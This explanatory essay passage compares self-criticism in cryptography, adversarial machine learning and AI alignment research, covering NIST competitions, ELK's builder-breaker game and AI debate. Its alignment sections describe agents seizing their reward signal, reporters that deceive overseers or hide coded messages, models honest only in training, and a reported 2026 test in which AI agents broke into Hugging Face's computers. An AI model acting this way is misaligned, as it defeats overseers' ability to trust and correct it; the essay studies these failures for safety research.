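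GiveWell paid $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, for a critique of its estimate for deworming programmes. GiveWell had not allowed for evidence that the benefits shrink over time, and expected the correction to lower its estimate by 10 to 30 per cent. Organizations can therefore reward criticism that exposes their own mistakes, at least when they can fix the problem by changing a number.

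A few weeks after the contest winners were announced, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's biggest donors, and a court later convicted him of fraud. One contest entry had warned that the movement's dependence on his money created a conflict of interest, but it did not win a top prize. The judges could not have known about the fraud, but most of them belonged to the movement whose donor the entry criticized. Organizers could reduce that problem by appointing outside judges.

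### When only confident authors volunteer

Red teams and ERROR examine work only when its authors agree, and authors who suspect a serious flaw have good reason to refuse. ERROR's 500 francs is little compensation for losing a well-known paper. Suppose that 40 of the 134 papers ERROR selected had a major error, and that authors agreed to a review of 2 of those 40 and 15 of the other 94. ERROR would then find major errors in 2 of 17 papers, or 12 per cent, when the rate among all 134 was 30 per cent.

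The bias would be smaller if authors had no idea which of their papers were wrong. Even then, careful authors would probably be more willing to take part than careless ones, if only because they had kept their data in order.

Researchers' confidence in their own claims is less of a problem in an adversarial collaboration, because each side helps choose the tests that the other must face. But these collaborations include only researchers who are willing to work with an opponent, and only disputes that both sides think an experiment could settle. Contests and critique tracks don't need the author's permission, though critics who rely on public information can't check data that the author has kept private.

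When journals require authors to share their data and code, others can check a paper without asking permission. Abel Brodeur and a large team (2024) reanalysed 110 recent papers from economics and political science journals with this requirement and found coding errors in about a quarter of them. Funders could impose a similar condition on grants, so that authors would agree to a later check before they knew whether they had anything to hide.

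## What happens in fields where every new design is expected to be attacked?

Anyone who wants others to trust a new cipher has to publish it, and other cryptographers then try to break it. Researchers who protect machine-learning models from maliciously altered inputs say they hold much the same norm, and expect authors to attack their own defences. Authors in both fields often miss flaws that others soon find, but cryptographers have organized the attacks so that most breaks happen before anyone depends on the design.

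### A cipher that its designer cannot break

Anyone, "from the most clueless amateur to the best cryptographer", can create a cipher that they cannot break themselves, the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (1998). In *Schneier's Law*, he quotes Charles Babbage, who remarked in 1864 that everyone with a slight knowledge of codebreaking is convinced he can devise a cipher nobody else can read. Schneier thinks designers are wrong to treat their failure to break their own cipher as evidence that it is secure.

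The strength of this evidence depends on the designer's skill at finding flaws. Suppose that half of all new ciphers are weak, and that a novice would find the flaw in only one weak cipher in twenty. If the novice finds nothing, the chance that the cipher is weak falls from 50 per cent to 49. If an expert who would find nine flaws in ten finds nothing, it falls to 9 per cent. Schneier therefore asks designers what they have broken before he takes their confidence seriously.

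Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher as a student in the early 1970s. As he recalls in *Beware of Snake Oil* (1991), the cipher added a stream of random-looking numbers to the letters of a message, and he believed that not even an intelligence agency could read the result. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory cryptography textbooks, where it was an easy codebreaking exercise set as homework.

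A simple example with invented numbers shows how such a cipher can fail. The letters are numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, and any total above 25 is reduced by 26 until it is back in that range. The stream starts at 4, and each later number is 3 more than 7 times the previous one.

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | D | E | A | R | B | O | B |
| As numbers | 3 | 4 | 0 | 17 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
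| Stream | 4 | 5 | 12 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 8 |
| Cipher | H | J | M | A | P | L | J |

The two Bs turn into P and J, so an eavesdropper learns little by counting how often each letter occurs. But if she guesses that the message begins with DEAR, she can subtract those letters from the cipher and get 4, 5, 12, 9. The first and second numbers differ by 1 and the second and third by 7, so the multiplier must be 7. Since 7 × 4 = 28, which leaves 2 after subtracting 26, she has to add 3 to reach 5. The fourth number confirms the rule, and she can then calculate the rest of the stream and read the whole message.

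Zimmermann's cipher did resist letter-counting, the attack he had in mind. Like Palmer with his unsuitable stain, he didn't know enough to see the problem, and more self-doubt alone would not have taught him. In 1991 Brian Snow, a senior cryptographer at the US National Security Agency, told him that he would never trust an algorithm by someone who had not "earned their bones" by cracking codes. Zimmermann admitted that he hadn't done so either. He built PGP from published algorithms that other cryptographers had already examined.

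Experienced designers make attacking their own work a large part of the job. Schneier's team spent more than 1,000 hours analysing its cipher Twofish, which repeats a scrambling step for 16 rounds. The team attacked simplified versions to see how close an attack could get to the full cipher, and its best attack worked on five rounds.

Cryptographers also reward people who break others' designs. Schneier advised newcomers to publish attacks on existing ciphers first, because most conferences accepted attacks, but not designs, from unknown authors. Psychologists who criticize published work have had much less to gain.

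### From a norm to a competition

NIST, the American standards agency, has turned this norm into a procedure. In 2016 it asked for new designs to replace the methods that people use to agree on secret keys and sign documents online, because a large quantum computer could break most of the current ones. The competition runs as follows:

1. Designers submit a complete specification, their own analysis of known attacks and a statement of the design's limitations, as NIST's *Algorithm Specifications and Supporting Documentation* requires.
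2. NIST publishes the designs for anyone to attack. It posts all relevant comments in full, according to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*.
3. After a year or more, NIST drops some designs and keeps others, whose teams may revise them.
4. After several such rounds, NIST turns a few survivors into standards.

NIST considers mathematical proofs of security but doesn't require them. Such a proof usually shows that anyone who breaks the design could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard, but the problem may be easier than they think.

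Competitors have a strong motive to attack one another. Jintai Ding helped design a signature scheme called Rainbow, and Ward Beullens helped design a rival called LUOV. Ding and others showed how to forge a LUOV signature in under 210 minutes. In 2022, when Rainbow was already a finalist, Beullens showed how to recover a Rainbow secret key in about a weekend on a laptop.

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) counted how many of the 69 designs that NIST posted in 2017 had been broken by November 2023. He called a design broken if someone had shown that breaking its smallest version takes less work than trying every key of AES-128, a standard cipher. He counted unclear cases as unbroken.

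| Designs | Number | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Unbroken after round 1 | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Unbroken, and NIST kept them for round 2 | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Unbroken, but NIST dropped them | 20 | 2 (10%) |

Attackers broke 21 designs in the first round, which lasted about a year. One attack ran faster than the legitimate program. Attackers demonstrated 20 of the 33 breaks, and the other 13 are based on estimates of how much work an attack would take.

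Every team had to analyse its own design before submitting it, yet other people found attacks that broke nearly half of the designs within six years. Some teams had little experience, which partly explains the early breaks. The count leaves out designs that teams broke themselves and never submitted, so it doesn't show how many flaws the teams caught on their own.

The last two rows are surprising because the designs NIST kept did worse than those it dropped. Bernstein calculates that a result this bad would have had less than a 1 per cent chance if NIST had chosen at random. He suggests that NIST may have preferred fast designs and that fast designs may be weaker, or that its choices attracted more attackers. The second explanation would reflect well on the competition, since attackers would have concentrated on the designs most likely to become standards. The evidence is weaker than it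 looks, because one line of attack broke four of the ten designs and another broke two more. Bernstein has entered these competitions himself and is a critic of NIST, but he lists the attack behind each break so that readers can check his count.

Designers sometimes repaired a broken scheme instead of abandoning it. The team behind Picnic, a signature scheme, had already revised it to avoid an attack before NIST chose the second-round candidates. But a patch may stop only the latest attack, much as Beta's list in Lakatos's dialogue covered only the exceptions found so far. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier recalls a client with no training who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's company broke it in a day, and when the client fixed it, the company took two days to break it again.

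NIST published its first three standards from this competition in 2024 and is now running a further competition for signatures. In May 2026 it cut the signature candidates from 14 to nine, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026). One of the nine is MAYO, which Beullens helped design. The next round should take about two years.

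### Eleven years without a break

Several years of public attack may not be enough to expose a design's weaknesses. SIDH, a method for agreeing on secret keys, appeared in 2011 and became the basis of SIKE, one of the 69 submissions. In July 2022 NIST selected SIKE for a fourth round. A few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest recommended version in about ten minutes on one processor core. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale had independently found a similar attack. Decru and another colleague later broke a larger version in 11 seconds.

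In SIKE, each person takes a secret walk through a vast network of elliptic curves and publishes the curve where the walk ends. Finding a route between two curves still seems very hard. But each person must also publish what the walk does to certain points on the starting curve, so that the other can complete the exchange.

Castryck and Decru used those points to check a guess about part of the walk without knowing the rest. In simplified form, a walk of 137 steps with three options at each has about 10⁶⁵ possible routes, far too many to try. An attacker who can confirm each step before trying the next needs at most 411 tries.

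The designers had considered the extra points. In 2017 Christophe Petit had used such points to attack altered versions of the method, though not SIKE itself. But nobody had found a way to use a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in a field that few cryptographers knew well. David Jao, one of SIKE's designers, told Ars Technica that cryptographers, himself included, did not understand as much mathematics as they should. Microsoft had offered $50,000 to anyone who broke a scaled-down version of SIKE, but nobody claimed it until Castryck and Decru's attack broke that version within minutes.

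SIKE's designers then acknowledged that it was insecure and told people not to use it. They had little choice, because anyone could run the attack and recover the key. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real internet traffic in 2019, but combined it with an established method, so breaking SIKE alone would not have exposed the traffic.

### Defences that fail a better attack

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, can make a machine-learning model misidentify it. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. An attacker with access to the model can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's answer, then shift every pixel a little in the direction that makes a wrong answer most likely.

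Researchers proposed many defences, but most later proved flawed, often under standard attacks that already existed when the defence came out (Schwinn, Scholten et al., *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, 2025). Unlike the designers of SIKE, many of these researchers could have found the flaw without waiting for a new discovery.

A made-up example shows how a weak test can mislead an author. A model classifies pictures by brightness alone and answers "cat" if the brightness is 0.55 or more. The defence rounds the brightness to the nearest tenth before the model receives it. One cat picture has a brightness of 0.62, which an attacker may change by up to 0.1. The standard attack first tries a tiny change, to 0.619. Both numbers round to 0.6, so the answer stays the same. This gives the attack no information about which way to change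 the brightness, and it stops. The author reports that the defence works.

An attacker who knows about the rounding ignores it when choosing which way to change the picture. She sees that darkening the picture makes the model less likely to label it a cat, so she goes straight to 0.52, which rounds to 0.5, and the model gets it wrong. This is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence. Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key, so that nobody mistakes a secret design for a secure one.

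Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted by the ICLR conference that year. Seven of them blocked or scrambled the calculation that standard attacks rely on, as the rounding does. They got past six of these seven completely and one partly. The other two, which involved training models on adversarial examples, held up roughly as claimed.

Adaptive attacks then became the expected test, and more authors tried them on their own defences. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues got past all 13 defences they examined, most of which had already been through such tests. They had picked instructive cases, so their result can't show how often defences fail in general. The same year, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran one standard set of automatic attacks on a broader sample of more than 50 published models. All but one did worse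 than their authors had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and others reported getting past 12 recent defences for language models, most of which had seemed almost unbreakable in their authors' own tests.

Authors' attacks on their own defences were often weak because they had no incentive to improve them. Authors want these attacks to fail. A programming error, poor settings or too little computing time can make an attack fail, which makes the defence look strong. Authors probably examine such failures less closely than they would a success, just as Mahoney's referees overlooked a mistake in a paper whose results they liked. Tramèr and colleagues also found that authors tended to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence instead of looking for the weak point in the new one.

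Some of these mistakes are easy to catch. Schwinn and colleagues describe two checks that researchers have used on image defences. First, an attack should do better with more computing time. Second, it should always succeed if the attacker may change the picture without limit, because she could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog. An attack that fails even then is faulty. LIGO's physicists likewise planted a signal to test whether they could detect a real one.

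### Why attacks have achieved more in cryptography

Designers' own attacks missed serious flaws in both fields, so the fields differed mainly in what happened afterwards. NIST dropped the broken designs, and attackers could turn to those that remained. No one had the job of removing broken defences from the machine-learning literature, and later authors often repeated a mistake that had already caused an earlier defence to fail. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, divided defences into those that researchers had broken and those that nobody had seriously tried to break. It contrasted them with ordinary software, which it said had become much harder to attack over the years.

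Better habits may not fully explain this, because machine-learning researchers may have the harder problem. Cryptographers can choose which mathematics to build on and discard anything that looks risky. Researchers defending a machine-learning model have to protect a system that learned its behaviour from data and that nobody fully understands. Even very capable systems have weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97 per cent of games. If defending such systems is hard enough, most defences would fail even if researchers tested them honestly.

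Prestige explains less than one might expect. Machine-learning researchers honour people who break defences, and the 2018 paper won a best-paper award at another leading conference. But few researchers specialize in breaking them, and Carlini is an author of the 2018, 2020 and 2025 papers. Cipher designers have usually broken ciphers themselves and bring that experience to their own work, whereas machine-learning researchers can publish a defence without ever having broken one.

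A clear test of failure helps, but it is not enough. A cryptographer who recovers a secret key has plainly broken the cipher, though cryptographers argue about attacks that need too much computation to run. It was also clear when a defence for an image model had failed, because the model misidentified a slightly altered picture, yet these defences kept failing. The lack of a clear test is a bigger problem for language models, because people disagree about which answers are harmful. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, and Schwinn and colleagues report that these judgments are often only slightly more accurate than guessing. They add that even an attacker with no limits could not reliably break a language model without a lot of human effort, so a failed attack no longer shows that the attack was faulty.

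Shared targets probably matter more. NIST's 69 teams all had to meet the same minimum level of security and publish their designs in the same period, so attackers could compare the designs and reuse what they learned. Researchers who proposed machine-learning defences used to choose their own tests. Croce and Hein could expose so many inflated claims because they ran the same set of attacks on every defence they tested, and image researchers later adopted public rankings based on those attacks.

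Cryptographers also had time to look for flaws, because NIST took about eight years to get from its call for designs to its first standards. By contrast, a conference usually decides within a few months whether to accept a paper on a new defence, and a language model may already have millions of users when someone proposes a way to protect it. SIKE's flaw went unnoticed for eleven years, but researchers found it before NIST had made SIKE a standard.

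These causes occur together in cryptography, and two fields are too few to separate them. Bernstein points out that nobody has compared competitions with other ways of choosing ciphers, so it is unclear how much competitions have contributed to cryptography's record. That record may also look better than it is, because an intelligence agency that breaks a standard has good reason to keep the break secret. These uncertainties matter in AI alignment, where some researchers want to copy cryptographers' habits and others doubt that the analogy between the fields holds.

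## How do alignment researchers try to break their own proposals?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks AI safety researchers should expect most of their ideas to fail, as most new ciphers do. Cryptographers can publish a design and give others several years to attack it, but he thinks AI safety researchers can't wait for someone else to find the flaws, because they may not get a second try if an AI smarter than its makers turns out to be dangerous. He therefore wants researchers to attack their own ideas first, and others in the field now do this routinely.

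### Expecting the design to fail

Yudkowsky starts with how often ideas work. Most bridges designed by competent engineers will stand, so an engineer who asks how one might fall is mainly double-checking. But if most ideas for AI safety don't work, a researcher who looks for reasons why a new one will succeed is usually arguing for something false. Looking for reasons why it will fail may be just as biased, but that bias usually favors the right conclusion.

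Yudkowsky also thinks that people shy away from thoughts that would defeat their own design, even after telling themselves to look hard for problems. His example is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would take up science and art. Yudkowsky describes an easier way to earn the reward. The AI could set up a device that sends it a long, encrypted string of zeros, which looks random and can't be compressed until the device reveals the key. The AI can then compress it to almost nothing. Yudkowsky suspects that Schmidhuber's mind was reluctant to search for such an answer, though Schmidhuber may simply not have thought of it.

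Yudkowsky thinks researchers who claim to have solved the problem and then wait for someone to convince them otherwise will not learn to produce good ideas. He thinks they should ask what their idea would do and whether any of it is still useful. But he also recommends showing designs to outside experts, who may be more dispassionate.

MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* gives an example of this thinking. Someone had suggested that an AI would be safe if it only answered questions in text, choosing the answer it predicted would achieve the user's goal. Viliam Bur imagined a patient asking for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI might tell the patient that death is certain and near, because it predicts the patient will then die by suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. When hiring researchers, MIRI looks for people who spot such flaws, but it also warns that there is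 "no sense in being infinitely skeptical".

### What AIXI would do

Yudkowsky's central example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI observes its surroundings, receives a numerical reward, and chooses the actions that will bring the most reward. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control the reward and use it to train AIXI to do what they wanted.

Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the reward signal. An example with invented numbers shows when this yields more reward. Suppose the programmers give an agent one point for each good day's work, and it has four good days out of five. Seizing the signal takes 50 days, during which it earns nothing, but then it can give itself a point every day. Over 100 days, honest work earns 80 points and seizing the signal earns 50. Over 1,000 days,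 honest work earns 800 and seizing the signal earns 950. Programmers who ran only 100-day trials could miss the problem, because honest work earns more over that period.

When the agent seizes the signal, it is doing what its definition requires. Nobody can run AIXI, since its choices are impossible to compute, but the definition is exact enough for people to agree on what it implies. Yudkowsky values this exactness because someone who proposes a vaguer design can answer any objection with "of course I didn't mean that". Alpha did much the same in Lakatos's dialogue when he claimed that a missing condition had been implicit all along.

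MIRI has used an exercise in which new researchers write a simple program that would do something useful and difficult if it ran on a computer with unlimited power. Those who doubt they can do this write a program that would destroy the world instead. Senior researchers then argue about what the program would really do. The newcomers learn that even a simple program often doesn't do what its author thinks, using an example they wrote minutes earlier and have little reason to defend.

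### The builder and the breaker

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a more definite procedure in *My research methodology* (2021). He alternates between thinking of a way to train an AI safely and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He mainly wants to rule out an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He rejects a method if he can tell any plausible story in which it produces such an AI or is too inefficient to compete with unsafe methods. Showing that a method works would mean ruling out every such story, but one is enough to reject it, so Christiano can discard many ideas on paper in the time it would take to test one of them.

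In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) try to break their own proposals in a game about an imaginary vault. An AI protects the diamond inside by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. Part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera would show after any series of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to a video they like.

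Some actions would tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake, and the video would still look fine. The predictor must contain some information about the tampering, or it could not predict the video correctly. Christiano and his co-authors want to train another component, the reporter, to use this information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They call the problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

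A round of the game has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training method. The first one is to train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.
2. The breaker describes a situation in which the method might fail. Here, the predictor represents the world very differently from people, perhaps as a list of what is at each point in space, with no entry for "diamond" or "robber".
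3. The builder describes the reporter that the method should produce. This is a direct translator, which converts the predictor's information into human terms.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the method might produce instead. This is a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's situation is implausible, and can ask for more detail to show that it is inconsistent.

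If the builder wins the argument, the breaker looks for another situation. If the breaker wins, the builder has to find another method.

The table shows why the first method fails. It lists each reporter's answer when asked whether the diamond is still in the room.

| What happens | Used in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Yes | Yes | Yes |
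| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it after faking the camera picture | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers throughout training, so training could produce either one. If the people who supply the training answers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator even scores better, because it makes the same mistakes.

### Three repairs

In the first repair, the training answers come from a person who operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then says what really happened. Suppose people could find 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. The observer thinks of three different ones, so sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives a wrong answer in training, and a direct translator does better.

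The breaker then imagines a reporter that simulates an observer who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator. But it will miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows, and a very capable AI might find such an attack.

In the second repair, AI assistants teach people the missing physics so that they can stage such attacks themselves and label them correctly. The breaker replies that training assistants that can explain everything may take far more computing power than training the vault's AI. For example, a program can predict how proteins fold even if nobody can say why a particular protein folds as it does. The breaker wins again because ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more computing power than the unsafe one, since developers might not use a method that needs much more.

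The third repair leaves the training data unchanged and penalizes reporters that use a lot of computation. A human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the whole scene, while a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. The breaker responds by imagining an enormous predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that simulating a person takes a million steps, and translating takes one step for every thousand variables in the predictor. The penalty favours the translator when the predictor has 100 million variables, because translating takes only 100,000 steps, but it favours the simulator at 10 trillion variables, when translating takes 10 billion. Christiano and colleagues consider this break less conclusive than the earlier ones, because simulating a person may also take more work when the questions are hard, and they could not rule out a set of training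 questions hard enough to favour the translator.

They went through nine methods and described a failure for each. That is a lot of self-refutation compared with the 13 statements the Loss-of-Confidence Project collected from psychologists. But none of the three had built a career on these methods, and readers expected each method to fail, so they lost nothing by breaking them. They had more at stake in the claim that ELK is central to AI alignment, which they argue for separately and which the game does not test.

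### A prize for solutions

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited outsiders to take the builder's role. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* told entrants that ARC could describe a case where each training method it had thought of would fail, and that such cases "may or may not come up in practice".

According to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *ELK prize results*, the contest ran in January and February 2022 and drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal won a prize if the judges thought it overcame every counterexample ARC had already published, so the winners had not necessarily solved the problem. ARC published a new counterexample for each main family of winning proposals.

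Sam Marks proposed penalizing answers that change completely after a small change in the world, since honest answers should not do this. In one example, a thief hides the pedestal from the camera by raising a screen that shows a picture of the diamond. The screen goes up faster with each attempt, until it rises between two camera frames and nobody watching could notice. A direct translator gives almost the same answer about the last two attempts. A human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe", because an observer would have seen the screen in the first of the two but not in the second. However, it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. A predictor might store its information as sentences, and inserting the word "not" into one of them would barely alter the predictor but would represent a large change in the world.

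The largest group of winners proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help, but a dishonest reporter could also earn the reward by hiding useful information in its answers. For example, if nobody can check what is happening on the far side of the moon, the reporter can make up answers about it that serve as a code. The judges gave prizes to proposals that ARC could break only by making a further pessimistic assumption about the world, and only honourable mentions to proposals that the simplest codes could defeat.

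Other entrants wanted to penalize reporters that draw on too much of the predictor. ARC answered with a variation on an earlier counterexample. A skilled thief tampers with the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the thief will take it. A reporter can therefore draw on less of the predictor by reporting what people will believe.

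The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concluded that most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. A few contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC. The overlap could mean that ARC's researchers had searched thoroughly, which would suggest that the game works well. But the entrants had all read the same report, and its example of a vault and two reporters may have led them to similar approaches. The contest results are consistent with both explanations.

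### Where the work stands in 2026

In December 2021, Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. Nobody appears to have published a worst-case solution since.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 to work on a more specific plan. He wants to explain a neural network's behaviour by analysing its calculations, as a physicist might work out where billiard balls will go without watching them. With such an explanation, researchers could predict how a model will behave in situations that were not in its training. The explanation might reveal, for instance, that a model gives truthful answers only when it detects that it is in training. In principle, it would also distinguish between the vault's two reporters, whose answers agree in training for different reasons.

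The plan assumes that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he puts this at less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if the plan fails, there is a good chance they will know within 6 to 12 months. Few of the scientists in earlier sections gave their own programme such low odds, or gave a date by which they might abandon it.

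### Is alignment like cryptography?

Bruce Schneier's maxim is to trust only designers who have broken things. In Arbital's *Show me what you've broken*, Yudkowsky applied it to alignment, arguing that newcomers should show they can find clear flaws in existing proposals before trying to solve the whole problem. A commenter objected that modern cryptography does not work like this, except perhaps in cipher design. "We couldn't break it" is generally the best anyone can say for a cipher, but the commenter thought researchers could say much more in the rest of cryptography and in alignment. A defender of the maxim replied that breaking a widely used system brings prestige throughout computer security and shows competence.

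They were partly arguing about different questions, since one asked how to show that a design is safe and the other asked how to recognize an expert. The commenter is right that cryptographers can often prove properties of a design, though these proofs usually depend on an unproven assumption that some problem is hard to solve.

A correct proof can also establish the wrong property. In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer proves that a password checker will never reveal anything except "Yep" or "Nope". But the checker compares the letters one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible 20-letter passwords, but an attacker who can time the responses can find the right one letter by letter with at most 520 different guesses. She may have to repeat each guess many times to measure the delay.

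Alignment researchers have fewer tools for proving things. Christiano writes in *My research methodology* that he does not expect a proof of safety. At best, he expects convincing arguments and "some years of trying-and-failing to find a plausible failure story", followed by a lot of practical testing. In theory, then, people would trust an alignment method much as they trust a cipher, partly because years of attempts to break it had failed.

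Cryptography and alignment differ more in whom they defend against. Cryptographers face hostile people whatever they design, while a successful alignment method would produce an AI that isn't hostile. Christiano gives this as one reason the analogy persuades him less than it does others. Yudkowsky accepts the difference but thinks the same scrutiny is needed, because a designer has to ask whether the AI could satisfy its goal in some unexpected way.

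### Imagined failures and real ones

*I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, an online post, objects instead that computer security gives credit for a flaw only when someone demonstrates it, while hardly anyone has demonstrated the failures that alignment researchers propose. It mentions two exceptions, AIs that learn a different goal from the intended one and AIs that exploit loopholes in their instructions, but says these were toy systems. In another case, a predicted failure appeared in a very simple experiment but seemed to disappear in a more realistic one.

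Security researchers are less strict than this suggests. Bernstein counted some designs in NIST's competition as broken based only on estimates of how much work an attack would take. But those estimates concern a precisely specified cipher, and other cryptographers can check the arithmetic, whereas nobody can calculate how likely a future AI is to contain a human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues reply that today's models may be too weak to show the failures they worry about, and that there may be little time to find a solution once models are strong enough. This is a reasonable argument for starting early, but it also makes the worry hard to refute, because failing to produce the problem in today's models would be only weak evidence against it.

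The complaint about toy systems is out of date. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organization, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. That looks much like Hay's point about AIXI, which also did better by going after the source of its reward than by doing the task as intended. Christiano thinks that a model willing to do this differs only in scale from one that would try to seize a government, though an attempt of that kind is still a prediction. The break-in is also weak evidence about the vault, because nobody had trained those agents to report what they knew.

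### Does the worst case rule out too much?

A builder loses as soon as the breaker finds one plausible failure, however unlikely. Critics can object that this rule throws away methods that would usually work. Suppose three methods each fail in one situation in five. The breaker would reject all three. But if they fail independently, they all fail together in only 0.8 per cent of situations, so a developer who used all three would be fairly safe.

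Using all three methods together is no safer than using one if they all fail in the same situations. According to Christiano, many current ways of preventing bad behaviour depend on people recognizing it, at least when someone points it out. He thinks many of these methods could fail at about the same time, once an AI's plans are too complicated for people to do so.

Still, he puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at only 20 to 30 per cent, even though they would lose his game. He also thinks developers may fail to apply them well enough, but he has never proposed dropping them. In 2021 he thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only practical work mattered, so he wanted researchers to do both theory and practical work. The worst-case standard does harm only if people assume that a broken proposal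 is useless, and Christiano and colleagues expected a practical attempt at ELK to use many of the ideas they had broken.

### Who decides that a proposal is broken?

A cryptographer can prove that a scheme is broken by recovering the key, but a story about how a future AI would behave can lead to an endless exchange of "does not" and "does too". Yudkowsky's remedy is to state proposals mathematically wherever possible. ARC relies instead on clear-cut cases. For a counterexample to count, the model must understand the question, have the information to answer it correctly, and still give an answer that is plainly wrong. Answering that a diamond is still in the building after it has been removed would count, but a debatable answer about a borderline case of "tampering" would not.

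Filling in the details of a counterexample sometimes shows that it doesn't work. In one of Christiano's own stories, an AI simulated the world atom by atom, and people could not find the things they cared about in the simulation. When he worked out the details, he realized the story was impossible, because a computer cannot simulate in full detail a world that includes itself. He then found a more complicated version that avoided the contradiction and again challenged the method he had been defending.

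A researcher who reviewed the procedure for an alignment newsletter liked it but doubted he could use it. Nobody can fully control what an AI learns or how it will behave in new circumstances, so a breaker could raise this objection to any method. Christiano replied that a story has to include what the AI learned and why that led to disaster, and that he keeps adding details until the story either contradicts itself or convinces him. He admitted that no story can specify everything and that he has to judge when to stop. The reviewer still doubted he could reproduce that judgement.

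Researchers can agree that they should attack their own work and still disagree about whether an attack has succeeded. When a critic complained that people kept proposing alignment schemes and leaving Yudkowsky to find the flaws, one researcher replied that he did try to break his own proposals but did not accept Yudkowsky's criticisms of them.

Independent judges might help. One reader of the ELK report suggested a tournament between people who build proposals and people who try to break them. ARC instead held a narrower contest that only asked for proposals, and ARC itself decided which ones it had broken.

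## Have alignment researchers given up or corrected their own proposals?

Several times since 2018, AI safety researchers have conceded faults in proposals they had already promoted or built a team around, both in methods for making AI safer and in measurements of what AI can do. Conceding such a fault is harder than breaking a method in the builder-breaker game.

### Two AIs and a judge

In 2018 the OpenAI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for people to supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Two copies of the AI defend different answers to a question, and a person judges which one argued better. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. One debater objects to a particular step, the other defends it with smaller steps, and they go on until they disagree about something simple enough for the judge to check. The method works only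 if lies are easier to expose than to defend.

Irving and his co-authors supported debate with a mathematical result. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with very little can get correct answers to a very wide range of problems, including some whose full solutions would be too long for anyone to write out.

Christiano and Elizabeth Barnes, who later founded METR, then tested the idea on people. *Debate update* describes debates about physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics. The dishonest debaters kept finding tricks, so the researchers kept changing the rules. Some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. If the debaters were AIs, the opponent could question a saved copy that didn't know how the debate had continued. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the early part answered instead.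 Other debaters could stall by repeatedly returning to the same question, so the researchers made debaters give up part of their score to choose where the debate went next.

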